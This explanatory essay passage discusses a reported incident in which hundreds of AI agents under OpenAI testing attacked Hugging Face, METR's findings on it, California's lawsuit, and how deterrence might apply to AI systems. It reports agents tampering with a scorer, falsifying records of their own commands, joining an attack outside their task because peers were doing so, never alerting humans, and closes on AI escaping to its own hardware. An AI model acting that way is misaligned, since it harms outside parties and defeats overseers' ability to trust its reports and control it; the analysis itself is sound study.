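The imagined penalty deterred the agents from the simple cheat, but they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. They also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained small tests of this. Fear of exposure gives covert adversaries a reason to hide their cheating better as well as a reason to stop.

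Threatening to shut the agents down would probably have achieved less, since their runs were going to end anyway and some willingly gave up their own chances. A lower score for attacking outsiders might have worked better if the agents had expected OpenAI to notice the attacks.

An attack with 700 participants should also have been easy to expose. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so was less than one in a thousand. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model, so they were much less independent than 700 human conspirators would be. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents behaved somewhat differently: another refused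 to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account.

The calculation for many holders has the same problem, because the risks from a thousand copies of one AI are correlated. All of them may hold back for 50 years, or nearly all may attack in one afternoon.

Hugging Face protected itself by denial. Many of the agents had stopped running on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the company locked out the rest the next day. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so it would not have known whom to retaliate against.

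OpenAI was the obvious party to threaten, even though it hadn't ordered the attack, because it had money and a reputation to lose and controlled the computers on which the agents ran. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. California sued on November 16, 2026. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

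California is suing the developer rather than the agents, claiming that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

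California is seeking a court order against OpenAI's practices, compensation for those who lost money, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million, only about four times the value of the computing credits METR used in its six-day investigation. The court order could matter more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

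The threat of such a lawsuit gives developers a reason to contain their AI systems, much as the threat of invasion gives a government a reason to police militants on its territory. This works only while the developer can still switch the AI off. If an AI had escaped to its own hardware, the developer would have no more power over it than anyone else, and fining the developer would not deter the AI.
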